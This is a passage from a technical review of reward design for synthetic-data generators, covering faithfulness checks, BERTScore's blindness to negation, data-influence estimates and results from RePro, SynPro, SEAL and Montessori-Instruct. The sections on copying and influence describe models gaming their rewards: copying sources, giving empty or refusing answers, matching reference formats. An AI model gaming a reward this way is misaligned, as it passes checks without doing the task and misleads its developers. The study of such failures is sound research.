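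Neither formula requires faithfulness, because enough extra quality can outweigh a failure to be faithful. In practice, quality and faithfulness didn't conflict much on the measures Yu and Xiong tracked. All four rewards rose during training whether they gave RePro's quality score a weight of 1, 3 or 6, though the faithfulness rewards fluctuated more at 6.

### Hard cases

To see what the three checks let through, suppose a source has 300 tokens. Suppose a token with a counterpart in the other text has a best-match score of 0.75, the average BERTScore of RePro's rewrites, and a token without one has a score of 0.45, an invented figure. The formatting doesn't change, so the structure check should pass every time.

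| Rewrite | BERTScore (0.65 needed) | Length (1.25 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Good paraphrase | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The same with one "not" missing | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The same with a third of the content left out | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The same with a quarter more text, all invented | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every row passes. The missing "not" lowers the score by about 0.0005. Even if the whole source were one sentence of ten tokens, the score would fall only to 0.73. (A real score would drop somewhat further, because removing a word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours.)

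*BERTScore* lists translations that its measure scores high even though they say "Tuesday" for Monday or "English" for the German language. The measure also wrongly gives a low score to a translation that converts 5ft 11in to 1.80 metres.

Part of the trouble with negation comes from the underlying model. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and compared the probabilities of a true and a false ending. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability every time, but when the sentence was negated, as in "A robin is not a ___", it gave the false ending the higher probability every time.

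Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review several tests of whether text metrics inherit this weakness. In one, Leung and colleagues (2022) tested BERTScore and similar measures on 20 sentence pairs and found high similarity even for negated sentences. Anschütz and colleagues also report how sensitive BLEURT-20, a related metric, is to different kinds of error. On their scale, an unrelated translation gets 0.81, a negation 0.15, and a replaced number 0.05, slightly less than the 0.06 for a misspelling.

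NegBLEURT is a metric trained on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentence pairs. Its sensitivity is 0.93 to negation but only 0.09 to replaced numbers, so training it to detect one kind of error did little to help it detect another.

In SynPro, Yu and Xiong replaced BERTScore with the similarity between embeddings (vectors for whole texts) from a newer model, and the student's accuracy only fell from 0.503 to 0.502. They conclude that the reward is robust to the choice of model. But the swap doesn't show that either version catches contradictions, because both measure similarity, and the embedding model that Anschütz and colleagues tested was about as insensitive to negation as BLEURT-20.

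The job-interview page from RePro is a subtler case, because the rewrite turned the user's "i THINK" into a confident worked solution. Every number is right, but the source's doubt is gone, and none of the checks tests for that. If the user had shifted by one bit and answered 0x7F, a faithful generator would have restated the hesitant mistake with confidence. The rise from the 4.8th to the 97.9th percentile would then have moved an error from the discarded text into the training set.

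The page also shows a gap in the length check. The rewrite is within the cap, at 63 words to the source's 56, but the user's explanation grew from 17 words to 36. The generator had room for this because it deleted 13 words of comment and sign-in text. On a page that is half clutter, a generator that deleted the clutter could expand the real content to two and a half times its length and still pass.

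A language model that compares the two texts for meaning would be a more natural judge. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini compare pairs of answers based on retrieved documents, with separate verdicts on hallucination (claims without support) and comprehensiveness. Its overall preferences agreed with human annotators on 81% of 300 pairs. When asked to reconsider, o3-mini kept its verdict 97% of the time, so most of its disagreements with people are probably systematic rather than random, and a generator in training can learn to exploit systematic disagreements. Zhang and colleagues also found that general reward models that score above 90% on chat, safety and reasoning scored below 80% on these source-based comparisons.

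Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, test for missing content instead of asking for a judgement. They train a model to answer questions from a passage, writing a long answer and then a short one. To score the long answer, they replace the passage with it and check whether the model can still give the correct short answer. The same method would suit a generator that rewrites source text, with a reward for rewrites from which a model can answer questions written about the source. This would catch omissions and many contradictions, but not additions.

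### Copying

An exact copy passes every check but gives the student nothing that the source didn't. Yu and Xiong did not train a RePro generator on the faithfulness rewards alone because they expected it to copy its sources. Their prediction is plausible but slightly overstated. Under yes-or-no checks, a copy earns no more than any paraphrase that passes, so the reward doesn't push a generator whose rewrites all pass any closer to the source. Copying would be the unique best strategy if the reward were the BERTScore itself. Under a threshold, it is still the safest strategy, since a paraphrase might fail a check.

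In early experiments, Si and colleagues used a similar reward, given only for correct short answers. The model began to copy spans from the passage and lost the ability to write long responses.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the problem in detail, for models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker model finds supported. Copied sentences nearly always have support. In human labels for one dataset, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked it, against 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves. If a fraction $\rho$ of the sentences is copied, the expected reward is

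$$R = 0.878 + 0.103\,\rho$$

A model can therefore raise its score from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying everything, without making its own writing any more reliable. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, copying rose sharply, and the usual defences caused other problems. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Exact match with reference answers | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Words per answer |
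|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 73.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 36.9 |

A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Every trained version earned a higher reward than the original model but matched fewer of the reference answers.

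As a remedy, Pham and colleagues propose rewarding a sentence only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question, and the passages support it. Their method also calculates a separate advantage for each sentence, whereas ordinary GRPO uses one for the whole answer. Across four models and five datasets, the median effect was 38% fewer errors among the sentences the models wrote themselves and 46% more self-written sentences that were supported. Two judge models rated the answers as a whole about the same as the untrained model's, so the method improved reliability but not overall quality. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also uses finer-grained rewards, for small reasoning models. It reports that using GRPO to reward only the final answer made unfaithful reasoning worse, even when the answers were correct.

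This remedy would need changes before it suited a data generator, because a rewriter *should* copy code, quotations and sentences that are already clear. A rule against copying would encourage it to reword these passages, which does harm. In RePro, the quality score is the main deterrent to copying, since a copy of a poor page keeps its poor rating. It does not deter copying of pages that already have the top rating. Training left these pages out, but the finished generator still rewrites them. RePro's average BERTScore of 0.75 shows that its generator does not usually copy.

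### What RePro achieved

Yu and Xiong trained students of three sizes on equal parts human text and rewrites. They trained other students on the same human text alone, for about four passes, so that every student of a given size trained on the same number of tokens. The scores use the same 22-task scale as the earlier comparison of training methods.

| Student | Human text only | With ReWire (70B generator) | With RePro (1B generator) | With RePro (4B generator) |
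|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.363 |

The paper's headline relative gains of 3.7% to 14.5% over human text come from the 1-billion-parameter generator, with the largest gain going to the weakest student. With the 4-billion-parameter generator, the largest student's gain is 2.5%. After 50% more training tokens, the largest student's gain with the smaller generator had grown from 3.7% to 4.7%.

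RePro's gains are at least twice ReWire's at every size. The main comparison uses ReWire's published data, which came from different web pages, so Yu and Xiong also ran ReWire's prompt on their own pages with the same 4-billion-parameter model. In that comparison, the smallest student scored 0.199 with ReWire and 0.217 with RePro. RePro's rewrites are also good enough to use without human text. Training on them alone gave a score of 0.202, compared with 0.190 for human text alone and 0.187 for ReWire's rewrites alone.

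Another control is less convincing. To match RePro's total compute, Yu and Xiong trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on human text for four times as long, but with a looser quality filter. It scored 0.279, below the ordinary human-text student's 0.286, so it is unlikely to be the strongest baseline possible with that compute.

To measure faithfulness, RePro listed the key points of 30,000 pages and checked whether the rewrites supported, omitted or contradicted them. Its rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than prompted models' rewrites did. If each page has ten key points, about one point is lost or contradicted every two pages. The measure checks only the source's points, so it can't detect additions such as the unsupported "Despite initial advances" in RePro's Gallipoli rewrite.

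Yu and Xiong also removed the faithfulness rewards one at a time. Without the BERTScore reward, average similarity to the source fell from 0.75 to 0.56, below the 0.69 of a prompted model. Without the structure reward, the generator produced too much Markdown formatting, and without the length reward it wrote much longer texts. Each reward thus controls the feature it measures, as expected. The only ablation for which they trained a student removed all three rewards. That student scored much lower, which is good evidence that the rewards help as a set, but whether each of them helps a student is unknown.

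### Should generated data stay close to its source?

The most direct argument for grounding generated text in a source is that it limits invention. Grounding also limits leakage, where the generator adds knowledge from its own pretraining. Leakage makes an experiment hard to interpret because the student may improve by learning facts from a stronger model rather than by using the source better.

Larger models, which have learned more facts, may be more prone to overriding a source with what they learned. Si and colleagues report how accurately models answer questions about passages with real facts and passages with deliberately altered ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters was right 59% of the time on the real facts and 58% on the altered ones. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 67% and 55%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 90% and 58%. These results are for question answering, not rewriting,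 but they suggest that a small generator like RePro's has an advantage in faithfulness as well as speed. They also suggest that a good test for any rewriter is to change the facts in a source and check whether the rewrite keeps the changes.

Yu and Xiong's other concern is distribution collapse, in which models that train on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare words, topics and facts of human writing. In RePro's largest setting, adding WRAP's rewrites lowered the student's score from 0.354 to 0.340, which they attribute to limited diversity and drift from the original text. This is consistent with collapse but doesn't test for it, because collapse builds up over many generations and the students trained on only one generation of synthetic text, mixed half-and-half with human text. Checking each page separately may not prevent collapse, since a million rewrites could each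 be faithful and still share the same few turns of phrase.

One argument against grounding is that a faithful rewrite adds no knowledge. Yu and Xiong tested an ungrounded alternative, in which a 30-billion-parameter model wrote varied questions and answers about good pages with no faithfulness reward. The smallest student scored higher with this data than with RePro's rewrites on world knowledge (0.230 against 0.212) and reading comprehension (0.112 against 0.072), but its average over all tasks was lower (0.208 against 0.217). Yu and Xiong attribute much of the knowledge gain to the generator's own knowledge. That may be right, but the two generators also differed in size, format and the pages they used, and practice with questions and answers probably helps on tests made of questions.

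A faithful rewrite can still teach the student something new if the student would not otherwise have read the source. Nearly two-thirds of the rewrites that RePro selected came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded, so their facts were mostly new to the student. When Yu and Xiong used only rewrites of such pages, they kept 77% of the gain. However, these rewrites also repeat the pages' errors in better prose.

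SynPro is the harder test because its student has already been trained on every source. In one experiment, Yu and Xiong built the generator from the 400-million-parameter student itself, after some instruction tuning, so it had little outside knowledge to leak. A new student trained with its rewrites reached an accuracy of 0.498, compared with 0.468 for repeating the human text and 0.503 for the usual generator. The scorers still reflected larger models' preferences, but most of the benefit evidently didn't depend on facts from a stronger generator.

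The value of grounding depends on the student model. A small model can benefit from true facts that a much larger generator adds to the source, and strict faithfulness excludes them. A developer trying to build the strongest model available has no better model to learn from, so the generator's additions are mostly things the student could learn elsewhere, mixed with errors. That developer needs rewrites that teach more from the same facts, but a faithfulness score doesn't measure what the student has already learned.

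## Data influence: definition and estimation

Data influence does take account of what the student has already learned, because computing it requires the student itself. The direct test is to measure the student's loss on the reference set, train the student on one example, and measure the loss again. The influence of the example is the amount by which the loss falls:

$$I(x) = L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid M) - L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid M_x)$$

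Here $x$ is the example, $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference set, $M$ and $M_x$ are the student before and after this extra training, and $L$ is the average loss. If training on $x$ lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.49, the influence of $x$ is +0.01. If it raises the loss to 2.51, the influence is −0.01.

With this formula, positive influence means that the example helps, but some papers use the opposite sign. Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, the usual starting point for work on influence, measures how the loss changes as an example gains weight, so helpful examples have negative influence. *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), which presents a method for selecting pretraining text, starts with that convention and then flips the sign, as does the appendix to SynPro. A developer who mixed up the two conventions would train a generator to write text that harms the student.

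What counts as helpful depends on the reference set. SynPro uses FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN doesn't overlap with the tests Yu and Xiong use to evaluate the student.

### Quality, difficulty and novelty

A quality score depends only on the text, while influence also depends on the student, how far its training has gone, and the reference set. A clear explanation of long division helps a student that can't divide, provided the reference set contains some arithmetic, but does almost nothing for a student that already divides well.

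Yu and Xiong measured how much influence shifts during training. For a 1.1-billion-parameter student, influence scores after 11 billion tokens correlated only weakly with later ones, so the texts that helped early were often not the ones that helped later. The scores after 22 and 44 billion tokens agreed closely because the student had largely stopped improving by then. The share of texts with positive influence also fell quickly as the student memorised its corpus, although the texts, and so their quality scores, stayed the same.

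Difficulty is the student's loss on the text. A random password is extremely hard to predict, but learning it helps with nothing else. Content is novel if the student has not seen it before, but novel content can be useless, as a stranger's phone number is. Yu and Xiong describe the influence reward as steering the generator towards content that the student has not yet learned, but the content must also be relevant to the reference set.

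### The first-order estimate

The direct test requires a training step and a pass over the whole reference set for every candidate text. Calculus gives an estimate that takes less computation.

The *gradient* of a loss lists, for each of the student's parameters, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the loss on the text, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of the loss on the reference set, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One step on $x$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_x$. If the step is small, the reference loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

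$$L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid M - \eta g_x) \approx L(D_{\text{ref}} \mid M) - \eta\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_x$$

Subtracting the new loss from the old one gives the estimate:

$$I(x) \approx \eta\, g_x \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The product is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. Difficulty is therefore different from influence. A surprising text tends to have a long gradient, but training on it won't lower the reference loss unless its gradient points in a similar direction to the reference gradient.

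### Reversing the test

The product is the same in either order, so the student can take its step on the reference set instead. If $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the student after that step, the same approximation gives

$$L(x \mid M) - L(x \mid M_{\text{ref}}) \approx \eta\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_x$$

The left-hand side is SynPro's influence reward, the amount by which training on the reference set makes the candidate text easier to predict.

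The reversed test takes far less computation than the direct test. Suppose a developer wants to score 100,000 candidates using a reference set of 1,000 texts. The direct test takes 100,000 separate updates and 100 million forward passes, in which the student computes its loss on a text without learning from it. The reversed test takes one update on the reference set and 200,000 forward passes, two per candidate. It also avoids computing a gradient for each candidate. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports that computing a gradient took up to 10.9 times as long as a forward pass in tests on an image model.

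Ko and colleagues proposed the reversal and checked it on image classifiers. With logistic regression, a simple model that is almost free of training noise, the scores from the two directions correlated at 0.97 to 1.00. The rankings correlated less, at 0.73 to 0.90, partly because many examples had nearly equal scores. Eight rewrites of one page will often have nearly equal influence too, and GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so the lower rank correlation matters for a generator. For a neural network the score correlations were also high (0.86 to 0.98), but this test compared groups of images whose share of wrong labels ranged from none to all, and such groups are much easier to tell apart.

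Under GRPO, the reward in the direct test depends only on the reference loss after the step, because the loss before training is the same for every rollout and cancels out. In the reversed test, each rewrite has its own starting loss, which does not cancel. A rewrite can earn a high reward because it contains something useful, or because it becomes more predictable through its resemblance to the reference set in wording or format.

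### An example with two parameters

A toy student shows how the calculations compare. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Given inputs $p$ and $q$, it predicts $ap + bq$. Its loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

The reference set has one item, with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. The student predicts 0, so its loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient is the error times the inputs, which is −2 × (1, 1) = (−2, −2).

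Suppose a training example has inputs (1, 0) and answer 1. The student's loss on it is 0.5, and the gradient is −1 × (1, 0) = (−1, 0).

- **Gradient product:** 0.1 × [(−1)(−2) + (0)(−2)] = 0.20.
- **Reversed test:** a step on the reference item moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.2). The student now predicts 0.2 for the example, and its loss falls from 0.5 to ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The score is 0.18.
- **Direct test:** a step on the example moves the parameters to (0.1, 0). The student now predicts 0.1 for the reference item, and its loss falls from 2 to ½ × 1.9² = 1.805. The influence is 0.195.

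The same arithmetic for three more examples gives the following.

| Training example | Student's loss on it | Gradient product | Reversed test | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful: inputs (1, 0), answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.195 |
| Hard but unrelated: inputs (1, −1), answer 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading: inputs (0, 1), answer −1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.205 |
| Helpful, with a huge gradient: inputs (8, 0), answer 8 | 32 | 12.80 | 11.52 | −7.68 |

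Both estimates are close to the true values for the first three examples. The last example has the same target as the first, $a = 1$, but its gradient is 64 times as long, so a single step takes $a$ to 6.4. Both estimates predict an improvement several times larger than the entire reference loss, although the step makes the student much worse. Real training uses smaller steps and often caps the length of the gradient, so errors this extreme should be rare. But any estimate that relies on the slope at the starting point will tend to overestimate the benefit of texts with large gradients.

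### One-step training

Koh and Liang's formula has one more ingredient than the gradient product. With positive meaning helpful, it is

$$I(x) \approx g_{\text{ref}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_x$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula describes a model that has finished training and sits exactly at its optimum, and $H^{-1}$ determines how far that optimum would move if $x$ had slightly more weight. For a language model, $H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can compute it in full.

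Yu and colleagues use the formula as motivation but measure influence directly. They train the current student on one text for one step and compare the reference loss before and after, which avoids the slope approximation. Because this is too slow for a whole corpus, they test a small sample and train a small language model, BERT-base, to predict the results for the rest. They repeat the process every 10,000 training steps so that the predictions reflect the current student.

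Selecting text with MATES raised a 410-million-parameter student's average accuracy from 44.5% with random selection to 45.8%. LESS, which compares gradients, reached 44.6% and took about 30 times as much compute in total. The gain from selection almost disappears when there is little text to choose from. In SynPro's main small-model setting, MATES scored 0.471, against 0.468 for simply repeating the corpus.

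*Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024) applies the one-step test to synthetic data. Its generator writes instructions with responses, and its reference set is Alpaca GPT-4, which contains 52,000 instruction examples. The method uses only the sign of the influence. Each training pair has one example that helped the student and one that harmed it, and the generator learns to prefer the helpful one through direct preference optimisation, which needs no numerical reward. This protects the generator from errors in the size of the scores, but it treats an example that barely helped the same as one that helped a great deal.

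### Allowing for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. Both keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares. For each parameter, Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so parameters whose gradients are usually large don't dominate the update. As a result, the direction of the student's update can differ a lot from the gradient of the text.

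The influence estimate of Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, replaces the text's gradient with Adam's update direction, $\Gamma$, and the product with a cosine:

$$I_{\text{Adam}}(x) = \sum_i \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(g_{\text{ref}}(\theta_i),\ \Gamma(x, \theta_i)\big)$$

The sum runs over saved copies of the student, $\theta_i$, from different points in training, and $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate around each point. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1.

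This removes the advantage of large gradients. In the toy example, the cosine between the plain gradients is 0.71 for both the ordinary helpful example and the one with the huge gradient. The disadvantage is that a plain cosine ignores gradient length, so it can't distinguish a text the student has nearly mastered, which has a short gradient, from one the student could still learn much from. OptimSyn's version retains some information about length, because Adam mixes each new gradient with averages of earlier ones, and a very short gradient barely affects the mixture.

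Fan and colleagues train a model to write a set of criteria for each source document. A larger, fixed model with 235 billion parameters then follows the criteria to write a question and answer. The smaller model's reward is the influence of that pair.

They also trained students on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 examples from their synthetic data and compared each subset's total influence with its student's accuracy. Influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones, and the benefit levelled off slightly at the highest scores. This is direct evidence that influence tracks usefulness across sets of thousands of examples, but GRPO has to rank a handful of outputs for one source.

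### Exact metagradients and the dataset-level aim

The Dataset Policy Gradient, the method of Thrush and colleagues, starts from the aim of making the whole dataset produce a good student and works out what each text contributed. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts.
2. A fresh copy of the student trains on them for one or more steps. Every text has a weight of 1 in the training loss.
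3. The developer's metric $\Phi$ gives the trained student a score. It can be the loss on a reference set or any other quantity with a computable slope.
4. The method works backwards through the student's training to find how fast $\Phi$ would rise if each text's weight increased slightly. These slopes, called *metagradients*, are the rewards for GRPO.

If the student takes one SGD step, the metagradient is essentially the gradient product, except that it uses the reference gradient at the point where the student ends up, which can matter. In the toy example with the huge gradient, the student ends at (6.4, 0), where the reference gradient is (4.4, 4.4). The metagradient is 0.1 × (4.4)(−64) = −28.16. This has the right sign, unlike both of the low-compute estimates, but it doesn't match the size of the harm.

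With more steps, the metagradient also includes a text's effect on everything the student learns afterwards, and it can follow Adam's arithmetic exactly. Thrush and colleagues found that following Adam was essential in practice. Generators trained with Adam-based metagradients succeeded on tasks where the SGD version mostly failed, even when the student took only one step. SynPro's derivation assumes SGD, although its student trains with AdamW. The reversal is also less exact under Adam, because Adam's scaling depends partly on the gradient it receives, which differs between the two directions.

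Metagradients need far more compute than two forward passes. In the largest experiment, each update to the generator used 98,304 rewrites, on which the student, a small 2019 model called GPT-2, trained for 96 steps. There was only enough compute to train a larger student for one step.

Thrush and colleagues also prove that updating the generator with per-text metagradients as rewards moves it in nearly the same direction as directly improving the dataset-level aim, the student's expected score. The gap between the two directions is small if the student trains with large batches and a low learning rate, and doesn't train too long for that rate.

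The gap exists because a generator can't change a text's weight, only how often it writes the text. Writing a text 10% more often has the same average effect on the student's gradient as giving it 10% more weight, but the random variation between batches is different. Large batches and small steps make that variation matter less.

The theorem makes stricter assumptions than the experiments do. It requires the student to train with SGD and to have a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl. No large language model has such a loss. The proof also replaces GRPO with a simpler training rule. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect the method to work, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. The theorem doesn't cover the estimates that take less compute.

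### SEAL: measuring the updated model

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) measures the influence of generated data directly instead of estimating it. In SEAL, the paper's method, a model reads a passage and writes training data about it, such as a list of its implications. The model fine-tunes on that data and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy determines the reward. The same model is both generator and student, though the paper notes that two separate models could fill these roles.

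The reward is 1 if the update improved the model and 0 otherwise, except that in the experiments with passages only the best of several attempts gets a 1. GRPO and PPO were both unstable with this reward, partly because the student changes whenever the generator does, so rewards from an earlier version of the model go out of date. Zweiger and colleagues therefore used a simpler method, in which the model writes several versions and is trained to imitate only the successful ones.

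Accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, higher than with data written by GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model chose how to transform the example puzzles and which training settings to use. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. This result comes from only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the small model could solve with the right settings.

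SEAL's reward has no approximation error, but computing each reward requires a fine-tuning run and a test. The method works because the updates are small and the questions are about the passage the model was just fine-tuned on. A page of web text in a pretraining corpus has no such test, and its effect on general benchmarks would be far too small to detect.

### How accurate the estimates are

Koh and Liang's formula predicts what would happen if a developer retrained the model to its optimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this suits modern networks badly because they usually haven't reached an optimum, and because the Hessian $H$ may have no inverse, in which case retraining has no unique result. The paper also cites four earlier studies that found influence functions inaccurate for such networks.

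*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the usual practical version of the formula estimates what would happen if the current model adjusted to one example while a penalty kept its parameters and its other predictions close to where they were. For a generator's reward, this is arguably more useful than estimating the effect of retraining from scratch, because the developer wants to know what another text would do for the current student and doesn't plan to retrain it.

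An example's effect on the current student can still fade or grow as training continues. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well estimates predict the final effect. They removed one example from one training step, trained to the end, and recorded the change in loss on a validation example. They then ranked examples by this true effect and by estimates that follow the whole of training, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. They trained all the models with AdamW.

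| Student and data | Learning rate | Estimate that assumes SGD | Estimate that follows AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Assuming the wrong optimiser roughly halves the correlation. Even the better estimate is poor for Llama at the higher learning rate, because small errors accumulate over the steps. In smaller networks trained on images of digits, the AdamW estimate ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, whatever the learning rate.

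One-step rewards such as SynPro's are therefore probably fairly accurate about a text's immediate effect, at least if they account for the optimiser, but they omit its lasting effect. Looking more steps ahead captures more of the lasting effect but also adds error. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to select training images, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

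Even the true effect of a single example is hard to measure. Ko and colleagues cite earlier work in which the randomness of training changed an example's influence by more than the size of the influence itself, so two complete retraining runs can rank the same examples differently. A one-step estimate from a fixed student is the same every time, but it may still be wrong about an example's effect over the full run.

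Tests of influence estimates on language models have given mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing examples or changing their weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a search formula that matches words, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a method can find the training texts that support a fact the model already knows, which is not quite what a generator's reward should measure. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to train on next.

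### Interactions between texts

MATES assumes that the influence of a batch is the sum of the influences of its texts. This can fail badly, as the toy student shows. One copy of the helpful example lowers the reference loss by 0.195, so a hundred copies would lower it by 19.5 if influences added up. They lower it by only about 1.5, because once $a$ reaches 1, further copies have no effect. A different example, with inputs (0, 1) and answer 1, has exactly the same influence at the start, but it changes $b$, and training on both examples can bring the reference loss to zero.

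A generator trained with an influence reward has the same problem on a larger scale. If each rewrite is scored separately, a million rewrites that teach the same thing can all score highly. Updating the student between rounds corrects this only after the student has trained on the duplicates. Metagradients capture part of the interaction between examples, since the student trains on the whole batch, but they describe only small changes in example weights around that batch. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies the problem by comparing linear estimates for groups of examples with a calculation that keeps the nonlinear effects.

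### What the reference set doesn't test

An accurate influence score can still reward the wrong text. Suppose that in the toy world the truth is $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and the reference item tests only whether the two parameters add up to 2. A false example, with inputs (1, 0) and answer 3, lowers the reference loss by 0.555, almost three times as much as the true example with answer 1, because it pushes $a$ upwards faster and no reference item tests $a$ separately. FLAN is far larger and more varied, but it also leaves much untested, including most of the facts in a web corpus.

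An example may also have high influence because it shares an incidental feature with the reference item, rather than the property the researcher cares about (*Under the Influence*, 2026). If the reference set consists of questions and answers, for instance, a text might score well mainly because it has that format. A generator can change a text's format much more easily than it can find something new to teach.

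Choosing a reference set close to the final tests makes the score more relevant but the tests less informative. Fan and colleagues took their medical reference set from the official test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark on which they also report results. Their checks found almost no overlap between the reference set and the evaluation questions, so they may have evaluated on different questions. If they used the same ones, the MedQA result shows only that the reward worked on the questions it was built from.

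## What generators learn to write when influence is rewarded

Under an influence reward, the generator tries different texts, and training reinforces those that lower the student's loss on a reference set. The reward doesn't describe good training data, so what the generator learns to write depends on that set. Generators have learned to write better practice questions, fiction in Spanish, and a 32-character identifier that no prompt mentioned. In one experiment, the generator stopped rewriting altogether.

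### Practice questions for a particular student

In Montessori-Instruct (2024), Li and colleagues used Llama3-8B-Instruct as the generator and trained it for two students, with 8 billion and 1.1 billion parameters. Before this training, the generator wrote 1,000 examples for the student's initial training. It then wrote about 10,000 more, and the researchers measured the influence of each one. They used these to build 6,792 pairs, each containing a helpful and a harmful example for the same prompt. After training on these pairs, the generator wrote 10,000 new examples to train the student. A second round repeated the process with the updated student.

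The table gives the results for the larger student. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred this student's answers to those of a student trained on the untrained generator's data. MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 Turbo marks out of 10. The last column is the average score on five tests with fixed answers, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge.

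| Source of the training data | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Fixed-answer tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 50.0 | 6.49 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.0 | 5.92 | 57.2 |
| Trained generator, one round | 54.9 | 6.90 | 59.2 |
| Trained generator, two rounds | 56.8 | 7.09 | 59.3 |

After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter generator trained for this student produced better data than GPT-4o, a much stronger model. For the smaller student, the two performed about equally, with win rates of 54.5% and 54.0%.

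The gains are much clearer on the two tests that GPT-4 Turbo marks than on the fixed-answer tests, where the average rose by only half a point. GPT-4 also wrote the answers in the reference set, so the reward favoured data that makes a student write more like GPT-4, and a GPT-4 judge may well score such writing higher. The paper's headline gain of 46% on MT-Bench appears to compare how far each dataset raised the student above its score before any fine-tuning (1.31 points after one round, against 0.89). The MT-Bench score itself rose by 6%.

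Li and colleagues got better evidence for influence from an experiment that changed only how they sorted examples into good and bad. With one round of training, sorting by influence gave a win rate of 54.9%, compared with 53.4% for sorting by GPT-4o's quality ratings and 52.3% for sorting by the student's loss on each example, a measure of difficulty. The differences are small, but the three methods ranked in the same order on MT-Bench.

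The trained generator wrote fewer requests to summarise or translate, and more writing tasks and specific problems. One helpful example asked how to move a package across a city given traffic, distance and cost, and another asked for a public service announcement about recycling. The harmful examples included requests for a 100-word explanation of artificial intelligence and a translation of a sentence about a hotel room. Li and colleagues describe the harmful examples as simple and uninformative, which is reasonable in hindsight, but few people could have predicted that the recycling announcement would help this student and the explanation of artificial intelligence would harm it.

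Some of what the generator learned carried over to other students. The generator was trained for the 1.1-billion-parameter student, but four others, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, also performed better with its data than with the untrained generator's data.

When Li and colleagues trained the generator to choose between responses to the same instruction, instead of between instructions, the win rate was only 51.6%. They attribute this to the smaller range of options. This matters for generators that rewrite web pages, because a faithful rewriter also has a small range of options when the source fixes the content.

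### Why RePro's influence run may have failed

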